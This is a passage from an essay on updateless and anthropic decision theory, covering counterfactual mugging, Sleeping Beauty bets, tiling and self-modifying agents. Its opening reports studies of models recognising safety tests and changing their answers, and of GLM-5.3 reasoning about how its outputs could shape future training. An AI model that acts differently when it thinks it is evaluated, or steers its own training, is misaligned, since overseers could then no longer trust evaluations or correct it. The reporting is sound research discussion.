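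The training in this period included no alignment tests and came before any safety training. On tests of ability the share stayed at zero, so the model had not simply become suspicious of everything. Longer reasoning does not fully explain the change either, because broader reasoning about grading and oversight also increased where the length stayed about the same. Reinforcement learning did not give o3 the information that it was facing an alignment test, but the model's pretraining text may well have described such tests. If so, the model had to match the scenario in front of it to something it had read about. The measure also counts only what the model writes down, so it could miss cases where the model recognizes a test without saying so.

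Models are worse at working out who is testing them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya quote the evaluation group METR's observation that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was being evaluated but named the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research, another AI safety group. In the o3 transcripts, "Redwood" appeared more often than "OpenAI" and could mean nearly anything connected with deception, evaluation or alignment. M could make the same kind of mistake if it had strong evidence that somebody arranged the room but weak evidence about who, because its guess would then depend on its prior.

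Published scores for recognising tests vary in what they measure. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Neo Research found scores of 60 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, 39 per cent for Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and 17 per cent for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. A model scored only if it both recognised the scenario as a test and changed its answers. V4 Pro's low score does not mean it was fooled, because its written reasoning showed that it had recognised the scenario as fictional.

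### Reasoning about the next round of training

Some models also reason about what training will do to their successors. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report noticing this in GLM-5.3, a later model in Zhipu's series, while reading transcripts of standard evaluations at Apollo Research, an AI safety laboratory. The model occasionally considered that its outputs might become training data. It reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and so become more likely later, or asked itself what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations. The researchers had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and the tasks mentioned neither training nor future models. The finding is evidence that a model can reason this way, but not that it usually does.

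Much of the information GLM-5.3 needed was public, including the fact that companies train models on their own outputs, which it had probably read. The tasks didn't supply the further step, "and this applies to me, now". That is a first-person belief, the kind that Lewis's two gods could not infer even from all the facts about their world. GLM-5.3 has an advantage over the gods because it can see its own words, labeled as the assistant's. But these transcripts came from evaluations, so the model was probably wrong when it believed it was in training, though it was broadly right about how such models are made.

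Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew during reinforcement learning, out of reasoning about how tasks are graded and what earns a reward. If they are right, nobody had to teach GLM-5.3 to think about its own training. Thinking about the grader helped the model score well, and reinforcement learning, which has no model of itself, kept strengthening whatever scored well. Removing every document about AI training from the data would make such reasoning harder to begin, but reinforcement learning would still strengthen any version of it that the model happened to produce, as long as it improved the model's score.

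## Deciding by the prior after learning that one exists

A model that works out what it is has lost some of its initial ignorance, but it could still choose as though it hadn't. The designer did something similar when she preferred the modest policy for M, but she chose before the toss. M is already running and knows the coin landed heads, so it is harder to see why it should give anything up for the sake of a tails world that did not happen.

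### Scoring policies by the prior

Fallenstein (2014), in *SUDT*, sets out a simplified version of updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai had proposed in 2009. The prior gives each possible world $\omega$ a probability $P(\omega)$. The agent might have to act in various situations, and a situation $i$ includes everything the agent would then perceive and remember. A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to each situation. Following the policy in world $\omega$ leads to an outcome $o(\omega,\pi)$, and a utility function $u$ scores the outcomes. The agent picks the policy with the highest value of

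$$\sum_{\omega} P(\omega)\,u\bigl(o(\omega,\pi)\bigr)$$

An updating agent waits until it is in situation $i$, replaces $P(\omega)$ with $P(\omega \mid i)$, and picks the action that is best under those probabilities.

The updateless formula has no term for whether the agent exists in a given world. The outcome in a world without the agent can still depend on the agent's policy, for instance if someone there has read the agent's code and acts on what it would do.

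The two kinds of agent behave alike in most everyday choices. Whether you would take an umbrella on a wet day doesn't affect what happens on a dry one, so you can safely ignore the dry days once you see rain. The agents behave differently when somebody predicts what you would do in one situation and rewards or punishes you for it in another.

### The counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) gives the standard case. Omega, an imaginary being that never lies and can predict what people would do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. You first hear about all this when Omega tells you that the coin landed tails.

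By the prior, a policy of paying is worth

$$0.5 \times 10{,}000 - 0.5 \times 100 = 4{,}950$$

dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once you update on tails, paying is worth minus $100 and refusing is still worth nothing. Omega adds that nothing else will happen as a result of your choice, so you can't hope for a later reward.

If you had known about the deal before the toss, you could have bound yourself to pay. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which you forfeit $1,000 if you refuse Omega. Since you learn of the deal after the toss, you can rely only on how you make decisions.

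One commenter defends paying the $100 by imagining that the coin had landed the other way. Omega apologises for not giving you $10,000, explaining that it predicted you would have refused to pay. You would then wish you were the kind of person who pays. The commenter argues that if you want to be someone who does X in situation Y, you have to do X when Y happens. Another commenter replies that Y has happened, the coin has landed on the losing side, and handing over $100 doesn't raise anyone's chance of getting $10,000.

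Fallenstein adds an entry fee to show what the disagreement costs. Suppose you must pay $1 before the toss to take part. The best plan is to pay the dollar and then pay the $100 on tails, which is worth $4,949 on average. Someone who does what seems best at each moment pays the dollar, then refuses to pay the $100 on tails. Omega foresees the refusal and gives them nothing on heads either, so they lose a dollar every time. They could avoid this loss by foreseeing their own refusal and keeping the dollar, but then they give up the $4,949.

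In another variant, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if you would also have paid on the other side. Someone who always pays gains $9,900, while someone who disregards the other side refuses either way and gets nothing. This seems a better argument for paying than the original case, because the payer is ahead however the coin lands. But an updating agent would also pay here if it took its own payment on heads as strong evidence that it would have paid on tails, because paying would look profitable even after it had seen the coin.

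The updateless calculation also depends on the probability the prior assigns to each kind of predictor. One of Nesov's commenters imagines "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If you meet No-mega with probability $p$ and Omega otherwise, paying is worth $4{,}950(1-p)$ dollars and refusing is worth $10{,}000p$, so paying is the better policy only if $p$ is below about 0.33. An updateless agent with a badly chosen prior can therefore do worse than one that ignores predictors.

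### A coin tossed before anyone was born

People who expect to meet Omega have an ordinary reason to become payers beforehand. In 2010 Fallenstein thought this was the only reason to pay, and devised a case where it doesn't apply. Suppose Omega tossed its coin a million years ago and would have changed the colour of the sky if it had landed the other way. Everyone who has ever lived has seen a blue sky, so everyone has always been able to tell that they would lose by paying. Nobody ever had a reason to turn themselves into someone who pays in this case, and Fallenstein concluded that nobody should. On this view, the best of some bad options is to act on what you knew yesterday, but not on what you might have known a million years before your birth.

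By 2014 Fallenstein had abandoned this position for two reasons, one of which concerns l-zombies, the possible minds whose programs nobody runs. If the sky had turned green, the people who remember a blue one would be l-zombies. Omega could still predict their decisions without running their programs, and act on the predictions. Their programs, like a real person's, would go through the step "I see a blue sky, so the coin must have landed this way". Nobody would hold the resulting false belief, but the step can lead to a bad decision, and through Omega's prediction that decision affects real people under the green sky.

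Fallenstein thinks people should still update their beliefs, even when they decide by the prior. In another example, Omega tosses a coin that has one chance in a thousand of landing heads, and it lands heads. Omega offers you a choice between a benevolent AI and the destruction of humanity. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have created the AI only if it had predicted that you would choose destruction on heads. By the prior, a policy of choosing destruction saves humanity with probability 0.999, and a policy of choosing the AI does so with probability 0.001. Fallenstein thinks you should choose destruction and be deeply sad about it, because you have every reason to believe that the coin landed heads and that everyone is about to die.

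So the agent uses its updated probabilities to describe the world and its prior to choose. Many people will take this example as a reason to reject updateless choice rather than accept its consequences. Fallenstein's other reason for accepting it is that rejecting it seems to lead to something worse.

### The button

Suppose you wake in 2100 after a long suspension. Omega tells you that humanity has either flourished or died out, that the two outcomes were equally likely beforehand, and that nothing you do now can change which happened. It hands you a box with a button. In Fallenstein's original story, pressing the button terribly harms you and your friends. In this version, pressing it destroys 1 unit of value, and humanity's survival is worth 1,000 units.

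Omega gives you the button in only two cases: humanity flourished and Omega predicted that you would press, or humanity died out and Omega predicted that you would refuse. Its predictions are wrong 1 per cent of the time. This leaves four possibilities:

| Humanity | Omega's prediction | Probability | If your policy is to press | If your policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishes | Right | 0.495 | 999, with the button | 1,000, no button |
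| Flourishes | Wrong | 0.005 | 1,000, no button | 1,000, with the button |
| Dies out | Right | 0.495 | 0, no button | 0, with the button |
| Dies out | Wrong | 0.005 | −1, with the button | 0, no button |

Under the prior, the expected value is 499.5 for a policy of pressing and 500 for a policy of refusing. Pressing has the lower value because it subtracts 1 in half of all cases.

Now suppose you update on having the button, and work out for each policy how probable humanity's survival is if you have the button and follow that policy. Both policies give you the button with probability 0.5, so the values are

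$$\text{press: } \frac{0.495 \times 999 - 0.005 \times 1}{0.5} = 989 \qquad \text{refuse: } \frac{0.005 \times 1{,}000}{0.5} = 10$$

Refusing to press the button seems clearly right, and deciding by the prior gives this answer without any special rule. Humanity's fate was settled before you woke, so your policy determines only in which of the two worlds Omega gives you the button. Pressing looks much better because someone who holds the button and presses it almost certainly lives in the world where humanity flourished. But an agent that presses has, in effect, chosen where to receive evidence and mistaken this for the power to save humanity.

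Not every kind of updating fails in this problem. Suppose you assign probability $q$ to humanity having flourished, and hold it fixed while comparing the two actions. Pressing is then worth $1{,}000q - 1$ and refusing $1{,}000q$, so you refuse whatever $q$ is. Updating on the button causes trouble when you also count your own choice as evidence about the world. But an agent that holds everything outside its own action fixed does badly in other problems. For example, it refuses to pay Omega both times in the variant where paying always earns $9,900.

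Fallenstein considers another repair, ruling out a world only if you would lack the button there under *every* policy. This gives the right answer here because each of the four possibilities includes the button under one policy or the other, so the prior stays the same. But Fallenstein calls the repair ad hoc because which worlds count would depend on which actions you happened to consider.

### Not caring about worlds without oneself

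Perhaps an updating agent could keep the prior and not care what happens in worlds without it, rather than think those worlds are impossible. Formally, it would give zero value to every outcome in which the version of itself making the decision doesn't exist, and still score policies by the prior.

In the button problem, this means counting only the cases where you are holding the button. Pressing is then worth 0.495 × 999 − 0.005 × 1 = 494.5, and refusing is worth 0.005 × 1,000 = 5. These are half the updated values, because each policy gives you the button with probability 0.5, so the ranking is the same and you still press. You now press because you want the holder of the button to live in a flourishing world, and you don't mind if humanity dies out in a world where nobody hands you the button.

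The choice of zero causes further difficulty. Utilities normally have no natural zero, so adding the same constant to all of them changes no decision. Suppose M's designer will build M only if she predicts that it will press a certain button. The world with M is worth 5, and M assigns zero to the world without M, so it presses. Subtracting 10 from every outcome makes the world with M worth −5. M still assigns zero to its absence, so it now refuses, although its preferences among actual outcomes haven't changed. Fallenstein therefore doubts that this method merely restates ordinary updating, which doesn't require a value for not existing.

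Some people might have such preferences. A commenter on *SUDT* describes someone who cares whether AI turns out well in the world they inhabit, but not in any other. Since they know that the coin landed heads, they choose the benevolent AI. Fallenstein accepts this, because a decision theory takes an agent's values as given. But Fallenstein also imagines being an l-zombie whose choices affect the real world, and expects to still care about that world.

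You could also take a middle position and care somewhat about the world where the coin fell the other way. If you give that world a weight $w$ relative to your own, you should pay Omega when $10{,}000w$ is more than 100, so any weight above 1 per cent is enough. If Omega offered only $101 on heads, you would need a weight above 99 per cent. Most people's reluctance to pay may reflect a weight below 100 per cent, which is not detectable at the original stakes because they are so lopsided.

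### Insurance sold too late

Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, accepts that a reasonable agent should become an agent that pays before it meets Omega, because it then expects to gain by doing so. But he argues that no agent has reason to pay if it learns of the deal and the result together, since it never had a chance to commit while it still expected to gain. "It lucked out", he writes, "and there's no reason to undo that lucking out."

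He illustrates the point with a case where Omega's payment depends on whether 17 × 19 is 323 instead of on a coin flip. In principle, you could rush to commit to paying in the second or two before you work out the answer, but it seems much more sensible to do the multiplication.

No agent can commit itself before it exists, so insurance against never existing, as Armstrong puts it, "always arrives too late". He imagines Omega telling you there was an even chance that someone else, with completely different values, would have been born in your place. If the two of you could have met beforehand, you might have agreed that whoever was born would do something for the other's goals. But from your first moment you are already the one who was born, so you gain nothing by honouring the deal.

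M could face a deal of this kind. If the coin lands heads, M may give up 1 unit of its computing budget. If the coin lands tails, the designer spends 10 units on the project M would have worked on, provided she predicts that M would have given up the unit. By the prior, giving it up has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 units. But M exists only if the coin lands heads, and then it can only lose the unit. There was no earlier time when the deal looked good to M.

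Similar deadlines apply to more ordinary agreements. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* points out that you can insure your house against lightning only before lightning strikes it. It argues that two major powers could likewise both benefit from agreeing to share power, but only while they are unsure which of them will gain a decisive advantage from AI. Such agreements are risky because people may commit themselves to hugely consequential terms before they understand them. Unlike in M's case, both powers exist while the outcome is still uncertain.

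Armstrong allows some exceptions. An agent may be unsure whether it is real or a simulation run to predict it. If the designer simulates M on tails to find out what it would do, then M might be that simulation when it faces the choice, and giving up the unit might earn the 10. But M then runs on tails after all, so this is no longer a case where M doesn't exist on tails. M would also give up the unit if a large network of agents had agreed to deals of this kind and was ready to enforce them, either to avoid the penalty or to share in the benefits.

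His last exception is modal realism, the view that all possible worlds are equally real. If that view is true and M cares about worlds where it was never built, M has reason to make deals that benefit those worlds. Armstrong considers this ordinary acausal trade, in which agents who can't communicate help each other because each can predict what the other would do. He sees no philosophical difference between another world and a part of our own that is too far away to affect us.

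Armstrong and Fallenstein agree about what a predictor would do in each case but disagree about whether an agent needs a reason it could at some time have acted on. Fallenstein's argument shows that a program's output can matter in a world where nobody runs it, but not why M, knowing it isn't in that world, should pay for what happens there. Armstrong's objection seems right on that point, but it has less force for the designer. She exists before the toss and may care about what happens if the coin lands tails, so for her the deal is an ordinary bet worth 4.5. She can write M to accept it for the same reason that someone who expects to meet Omega can sign a contract.

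### Whether a missed chance to commit is a fault

DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, develops a similar position into a general defence of updating. An "updateful" agent takes the action that is best by its current, updated probabilities, and committing to a policy counts as an action. So the agent commits to paying if it hears of the mugging before the toss, but refuses if it finds itself already "born into" the problem. DiGiovanni sees nothing inconsistent in this, because the agent does the best it can with the choices it has each time, and the world where the coin landed the other way "simply doesn't exist".

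This defence relies on the idea that a decision rule isn't at fault if it leads to losses only when agents can't commit themselves. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne applied the same idea in 2004 to agents who choose a disastrous sequence of actions, each of which looks reasonable when they take it. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), Meacham argues that the idea has surprising implications for several other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it. Anyone who rejects it can't excuse M's refusal by pointing out that M had no chance to commit, but they would still need a positive reason for M to care about the tails world.

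DiGiovanni concedes that someone isn't necessarily wrong to hold, as a basic principle, that an agent should make the choices that are best according to its prior. Arguments about sure losses persuade only people who already think that an agent's choices at different times should fit together.

### Bets among copies

An agent can also choose by the prior while it still doesn't know how the coin landed. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, proposes this for cases where a coin determines how many copies of an agent there are. In his theory, the agent decides using the probability an outsider would give each world, rather than the probability it should give each world from the inside, together with its values and the fact that identical copies make identical choices.

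He works it out for Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once on heads and twice on tails. Each time, the experimenters offer her a coupon that pays £1 on tails. Suppose she wants to maximise the total that all her wakings earn. At a price of £$x$ she loses $x$ once on heads and gains $1-x$ twice on tails, so buying is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2(1-x) - \tfrac{1}{2}x = 1 - \tfrac{3}{2}x$$

and she should buy at any price below £2/3. If she cares about the average waking instead, buying is worth $\tfrac12(1-x) - \tfrac12 x$, and she should pay no more than £1/2.

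People would expect these prices from a thirder and from someone who keeps heads at 1/2, but she reached both using the same probability with different values. Likewise, when the designer builds one machine on heads and a hundred on tails, a machine that cares about the total should pay up to £100/101 for the coupon, and one that cares about the average machine should pay up to £1/2. These amounts match the probabilities of tails that self-indication and self-sampling gave, 100/101 and 1/2 respectively.

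The match extends to one of self-sampling's oddities. If Beauty also averages over $B$ bystanders, who get no coupon, her highest price becomes

$$\frac{2(1+B)}{4+3B}$$

pounds. This is 1/2 with no bystanders, about 0.65 with ten, and close to 2/3 with very many. Under self-sampling, M's probability for tails moved in the same way as M counted more bystanders as observers. It was puzzling that a belief should depend on who counts. It is much less puzzling that a choice should depend on whom one cares about.

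Selfish agents are harder to describe. Suppose that heads creates either Beauty or an identical Snow White, with equal probability, and tails creates both. If Beauty values whichever of them exists on heads, because she regards them as psychologically the same person, she pays up to £1/2. If she values only her own body, she gives no weight to what happens in the world where only Snow White exists. Buying at price $x$ is then worth $\tfrac12(1-x) - \tfrac14 x$, so she pays up to £2/3. This second kind of selfishness requires her to consider a world in which she doesn't exist. Armstrong doubts that a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's device of choosing without knowing who one is, can extend to ignorance of one's own existence.

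Beauty can plan all this on Sunday, before the experimenters put her to sleep, but newly built machines didn't exist earlier to make a plan. Armstrong extends the argument to them with the principle that details outside the problem shouldn't matter. If Beauty lost her memory of everything before Monday but kept her knowledge and preferences, it would make no sense for her to pay to get the memory back before deciding about the coupon. So it shouldn't matter whether an earlier Beauty existed, and the machines should choose as she would have.

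This is consistent with his argument that pre-existence deals come too late. A machine deciding about the coupon doesn't yet know how the coin landed, and it may gain from buying. It imagines an earlier self only to help it price the coupon. When M's designer asks for a unit of its budget, by contrast, M already knows that it is in the world where it can only lose.

Copies that differ can't assume they will all choose alike, so Armstrong uses "self-confirming linkings", which are restrictions on the agents' joint actions that come true if all the agents believe them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. "We will both make the same choice" can be a self-confirming linking here, because if both players believe it, both cooperate. "We will make opposite choices" is not one, because two similar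 players who believed it would both betray. An agent that follows the theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same.

### Counting the copies twice

Adding anthropic probabilities on top of linked choices causes trouble. Suppose Beauty gives tails 2/3 on waking, as a thirder does, and also counts her choice as settling what she does at both wakings. Buying the coupon then seems to be worth

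$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 2(1-x) - \tfrac{1}{3}x$$

and she will pay up to 80 pence. She has counted the second waking twice, once in the probability and once in the stakes.

A bookmaker can exploit this. On Sunday he offers her a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, which she accepts because it has a positive expected value at even odds. Each time she wakes, he offers another bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. Counting the $12 she would win over the two tails wakings, she values the second bet at $\tfrac23 \times 12 - \tfrac13 \times 19$, or about $1.67, so she accepts. She then loses $2 overall whether the coin lands heads (17 − 19) or tails (−14 + 6 + 6). If she had used the outsider's 1/2 and counted the winnings from each waking once, she would have valued the second bet at minus $3.50 and refused.

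DiGiovanni replies that if Beauty can commit on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet. If she can't, when she wakes she will think tails probable enough to make the second bet worthwhile, whatever she accepted on Sunday. DiGiovanni also objects to choosing beliefs by how well they fit a decision theory, because Beauty's confidence in tails would then depend on things unrelated to the coin, namely whether she is selfish and how she treats her own choices as evidence.

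That objection seems right about beliefs, and an updateless agent can accept it. Beauty can believe that tails has probability 2/3 and still set her prices by the outsider's 1/2.

The same double counting can occur when everyone exists however the coin lands. In a problem by the forum user Psy-Kosh, Omega puts a million people in separate rooms and tosses a coin that lands heads one time in a thousand. On heads it asks all of them to name a side, and on tails it asks one person chosen at random. Humanity survives if everyone Omega asks names the side that came up. Being asked raises the odds on heads from 1:999 to about 1,000:1. But if everyone updates and answers "heads", humanity survives with probability 0.001, compared with 0.999 if everyone follows the policy of answering "tails".

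One commenter's remedy is for each person to claim only a share of the responsibility for the answer. If the coin lands heads, a million people decide together and each claims a millionth of the responsibility, while if it lands tails, one person claims all of it. Multiplying the updated odds by these shares gives exactly the original odds of 1 to 999. An agent can therefore update and still reach the prior's answer, but only because the shares cancel the update.

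### When an agent can treat a fact as settled

An agent that consulted its whole prior before every choice would do much unnecessary work, so it would help to know which facts it can safely take as given. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) defines orthogonality, which could help identify such facts. A finite factored set describes a collection of possible worlds as all the combinations of certain independent factors, much as a coordinate grid contains every combination of a row and a column. Two features of a world are orthogonal if no factor helps determine both.

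In this framework, let $A$ be the agent's choice, $E$ some fact, and $W$ everything the agent cares about. The agent observes $E$ if

1. its choice is orthogonal to whether $E$ holds, and
2. among the worlds where $E$ is false, its choice is orthogonal to $W$.

The choice can't affect whether $E$ is true, and if $E$ is false, the choice affects nothing that matters. The definition describes when the agent can safely *assume* $E$, even if $E$ is false.

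The two conditions guarantee that the prior and the posterior rank actions alike. The prior value of an action $a$ is

$$P(E \mid a)\,V(a \mid E) + P(\text{not }E \mid a)\,V(a \mid \text{not }E)$$

where $V$ is the expected utility in each case. By the first condition, the probabilities don't depend on $a$, and by the second, neither does $V(a \mid \text{not }E)$. So the action with the highest value given $E$ also has the highest value overall, provided $E$ has some chance of being true.

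Garrabrant notes that the counterfactual mugging violates the second condition. You can't affect the coin, but if it lands heads, whether you get $10,000 depends on whether you would have paid on tails. Transparent Newcomb violates the first condition. A predictor puts a large sum in a see-through box only if it expects you to leave a smaller prize behind when you see the money. You can see that the box is full, but whether it is full depends on what you would do. The button problem also violates the first condition, since your policy helps determine whether you hold the button.

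M can apply the same test to what it knows about itself. If the designer tosses her coin and nothing on tails depends on what M would do, M counts as observing heads and can ignore the prior probability of 1/2 when it acts. If she rents hardware before the toss because she predicts that M will need it, M's choice affects her losses on tails, so the second condition fails. If she builds M only when she predicts that it will follow her instructions, the first condition fails even for "M is running". In that case M can be certain that it is running, but it is not entitled, in Garrabrant's sense, to choose as if that were settled.

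Garrabrant suggests that real agents might assume such independence even where it holds only approximately. Suppose someone asks you for $100 when a coin lands tails, and you think there is a one in a thousand chance that anyone would have paid you $10,000 on heads for agreeing to pay on tails. Under the prior, paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.001 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = −$45, so you would refuse whether or not you treated the coin as settled.

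## Whether the prior survives self-improvement

So far, we have assumed that only the designer can change M's program. If M can rewrite its own program, the 1/2 in the file lasts only as long as M has a reason to copy it into the next version.

An agent that acts on its updated beliefs has no such reason. By the time M can design a successor, it knows that the coin landed heads, so it would expect a successor that hedged against tails to waste resources. M might still want a successor that stops updating from then on. A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that many agents will rewrite themselves this way because they expect their later selves to act against their present preferences. But the successor's prior would be M's probabilities at the time of the rewrite, which already give heads a probability of 1. M can't commit itself before it exists, so it will act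 on the prior probability of 1/2 only if the designer made it updateless from the start. It is less clear whether M would then stay updateless.

### Agents that leave themselves alone

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that a set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. Each version of the agent then produces a successor with the same properties, like identical tiles covering a floor. A single property rarely tiles on its own. For example, M might keep its prior because its decision rule favours doing so, but if M would discard that rule, it might discard the prior too.

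An earlier result concerns goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, model an agent whose every action has two parts: something it does in the world, and a choice of the policy or goals it will have next. The goals give each moment a score between 0 and 1, and each moment counts for less than the one before by a constant factor. In their example, a program that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it replace its goals with a rule that scores every moment 1. Suppose the factor is 0.9 and honest play earns 0.5 a moment on average, for a total of 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. Whether the program uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future:

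- A "hedonistic" agent scores future moments by the goals it will have then. It expects a total of 10 after the change, so it makes the change and stops caring about chess.
- An "ignorant" agent scores the future by its present goals, but predicts its actions as if it could not change. It expects 5 either way, so it may use the bug or not, and it can wreck itself by accident.
- A "realistic" agent scores the future by its present goals and predicts what its altered self would do. It foresees losing at chess, so it leaves its goals alone.

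Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will make only harmless changes to itself. They also note that agents built to model the world from outside, as Alexei does, are typically ignorant in their sense. Leaving M out of its own world-model would therefore put it at risk of accidentally making harmful changes to itself.

The theorem doesn't show that M would keep its prior, because it assumes that the agent's changes to itself don't alter its beliefs. But it suggests how M's ignorance could become permanent. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may delete its own exploration routine, since exploring usually lowers expected utility. Under Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, M is almost sure that opening the log would be ruinous. Thompson sampling would eventually make M open it anyway, but a realistic M could remove the sampling first.

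By one argument, M wouldn't want to rewrite its beliefs either. If M scores credences by their squared distance from the truth, as the designer did, it expects its own credence to do better than any other. Demski points out that this comparison covers only alternatives M can write out in full. If M's credence in some claim is 1/2, it expects an error of 0.25 from a successor that shares that credence, and none from a successor that will find out whether the claim is true. M can therefore prefer the better-informed successor without knowing what the answer will be.

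### A theorem for updateless agents

Demski and colleagues prove a tiling result for agents that use their prior to choose a whole policy at once. They assume the world is fair, meaning that an agent's results depend only on its outward behaviour. A world where agents got worse results for running C++ code would be unfair. For every policy that includes a self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without one. For instance, a robot could pretend to solder its own circuits and afterwards act as the altered robot would have. In a fair world both policies have the same value, so an agent judging by its prior never expects to do better by rewriting itself.

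Demski and colleagues find this proof unsatisfying because an agent that has planned every response in advance has no later decisions to trust. M would build a more capable successor so that it could think of things M can't. Demski and colleagues want results consistent with what Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, that an agent must be able to trust a successor without predicting what it will do.

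An updateless agent can also use its prior to choose each response separately, when the situation arises, but it may then fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose M presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the press, and then chooses again, knowing this is its second choice. It earns $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If M thinks its other self presses red with probability $q$, M expects to earn $5q$ from red and $10(1-q)$ from green, so it presses red whenever $q$ is above 2/3.

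An agent with this weakness has a reason to redesign itself, so the theorem for such agents assumes they face no such coordination problems. It also assumes that each self-modification changes a single response and that M knows its later selves will follow the same rule. M must also be able to estimate the value of a later choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They describe their results as mathematical sketches.

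### Trusting a successor's proofs

Earlier work on tiling studied agents that take an action only if they can prove it safe. Suppose M is such an agent and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. Since M can't foresee the successor's actions, it has to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. Because they share the same axioms, M therefore has to prove that its own proofs can be trusted.

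By Löb's theorem, a system of the usual kind that proves "if P is provable, then P is true" also proves P. So if M could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1 is true", it could also prove that 0 = 1, and its axioms would be inconsistent. M therefore can't trust a successor that uses the same axioms, a problem that LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls the Löbian obstacle. M can trust a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor can trust only one with still weaker axioms, so each generation can prove less than the one before.

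The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) introduced a paper by Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent could reason reliably about improved versions of itself. Armstrong had observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, which is why Demski and colleagues work with expected values instead of proofs. Their own proofs still require a probability distribution that can reason about itself, and the known framework for doing this without contradiction is computationally infeasible.

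A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's description of this research programme, asks how much the obstacle matters if designers keep the top level of the learning algorithm fixed. M's designer could do this by preventing M from changing the file or the code that reads it. The prior would then survive even if M had no reason to keep it.

### Different decisions, different correlations

An agent might also reject an updateless successor because it would cooperate with the wrong people. Finnveden argues this in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* for evidential decision theory (EDT), which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Alice and Bob each build a machine, which then decides whether to pay $1 of its builder's money to send the other builder $10. Alice can build a machine that never pays or an updateless one that uses her prior. She thinks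 Bob is equally likely to build either kind, and that two updateless machines would almost certainly make the same choice.

Alice's updateless machine would calculate that paying is worth about 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 dollars, so it would pay. But Finnveden supposes that Alice's choice of what to build gives her no evidence about what Bob builds or what his machine does. Whatever Bob's machine sends her, she ends up a dollar richer if her machine never pays, so she builds one that doesn't. The argument depends on nobody being able to observe or predict the machines. If each agent could see what the other had built, the updateless machine would be a much better choice.

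Finnveden expects the successors of such agents to benefit those whose choices were correlated with their *maker's* choice, and to gather evidence about who those agents were.

A critic of Demski extends the argument to agents that are already updateless. Suppose M decides on Monday whether to keep its design, and its successor decides on Tuesday whether to help another machine. According to the prior, Tuesday's decision may be correlated with facts that Monday's is not. On Monday, M would not want its successor to act on those extra correlations, so it would change the successor's decision rule. The successor could inherit the file intact but would use it differently.

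Demski replies that every tiling result depends on assumptions. This one assumes that taking an action has the same correlations as modifying oneself earlier to take it. Like fairness, this means that only what an agent does matters, not how it came to do it. The critic doubts that this assumption usually holds. A person programming an AI today is probably correlated mostly with other people, while the enormous computer that acts on that program a thousand years later is correlated mostly with other superintelligences. This objection seems right for a change that large. Demski's assumption is more plausible when M only speeds up one of its routines, though many small changes could add up to a large one.

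### Paying every week

Demski has also questioned whether an updateless agent *should* keep its prior. In a repeated version of the counterfactual mugging, Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have given you $10,000 for every week in which it predicted that you would pay. Each payment has an expected value of $4,950 under the prior, so if you should pay once, you should pay every week. After two years you will have paid $10,400 to benefit a world you knew from the start was not yours. Demski expects some people who would pay at first to feel foolish by the hundredth week.

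One way to justify stopping is to let the two possible worlds bargain. Suppose you have $500, Omega will come five times, and you maximise the product of what you end up with in each world. If you pay $k$ times, the product is

$$(500 - 100k)(500 + 10{,}000k)$$

which is highest at $k = 2$. An agent that maximised the average would pay all five times.

A broader problem arises because a learner needs a prior that covers many kinds of world. Demski imagines a world of lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to act on updated beliefs. An updating agent that finds itself on Earth stops considering the lizards, but an updateless agent does not. If the prior gives the lizard world probability $\varepsilon$ and the lizards pay $R$ dollars, refusing Omega is the better policy whenever

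$$\varepsilon R > 4{,}950(1-\varepsilon)$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, a reward of $5 billion is enough to make M turn down a good bet on Earth because of lizards it knows it will never meet.

Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior also made an agent obey an imaginary threat, but that agent could have refuted the threat by looking in the log once. Observation can't stop the lizards from influencing an updateless agent, because the agent already knows that it doesn't live in their world. Other imaginary worlds might reward the opposite behaviour. Demski accepts that some of these influences may cancel out, but doubts that all of them would unless someone designed the prior with this in mind.

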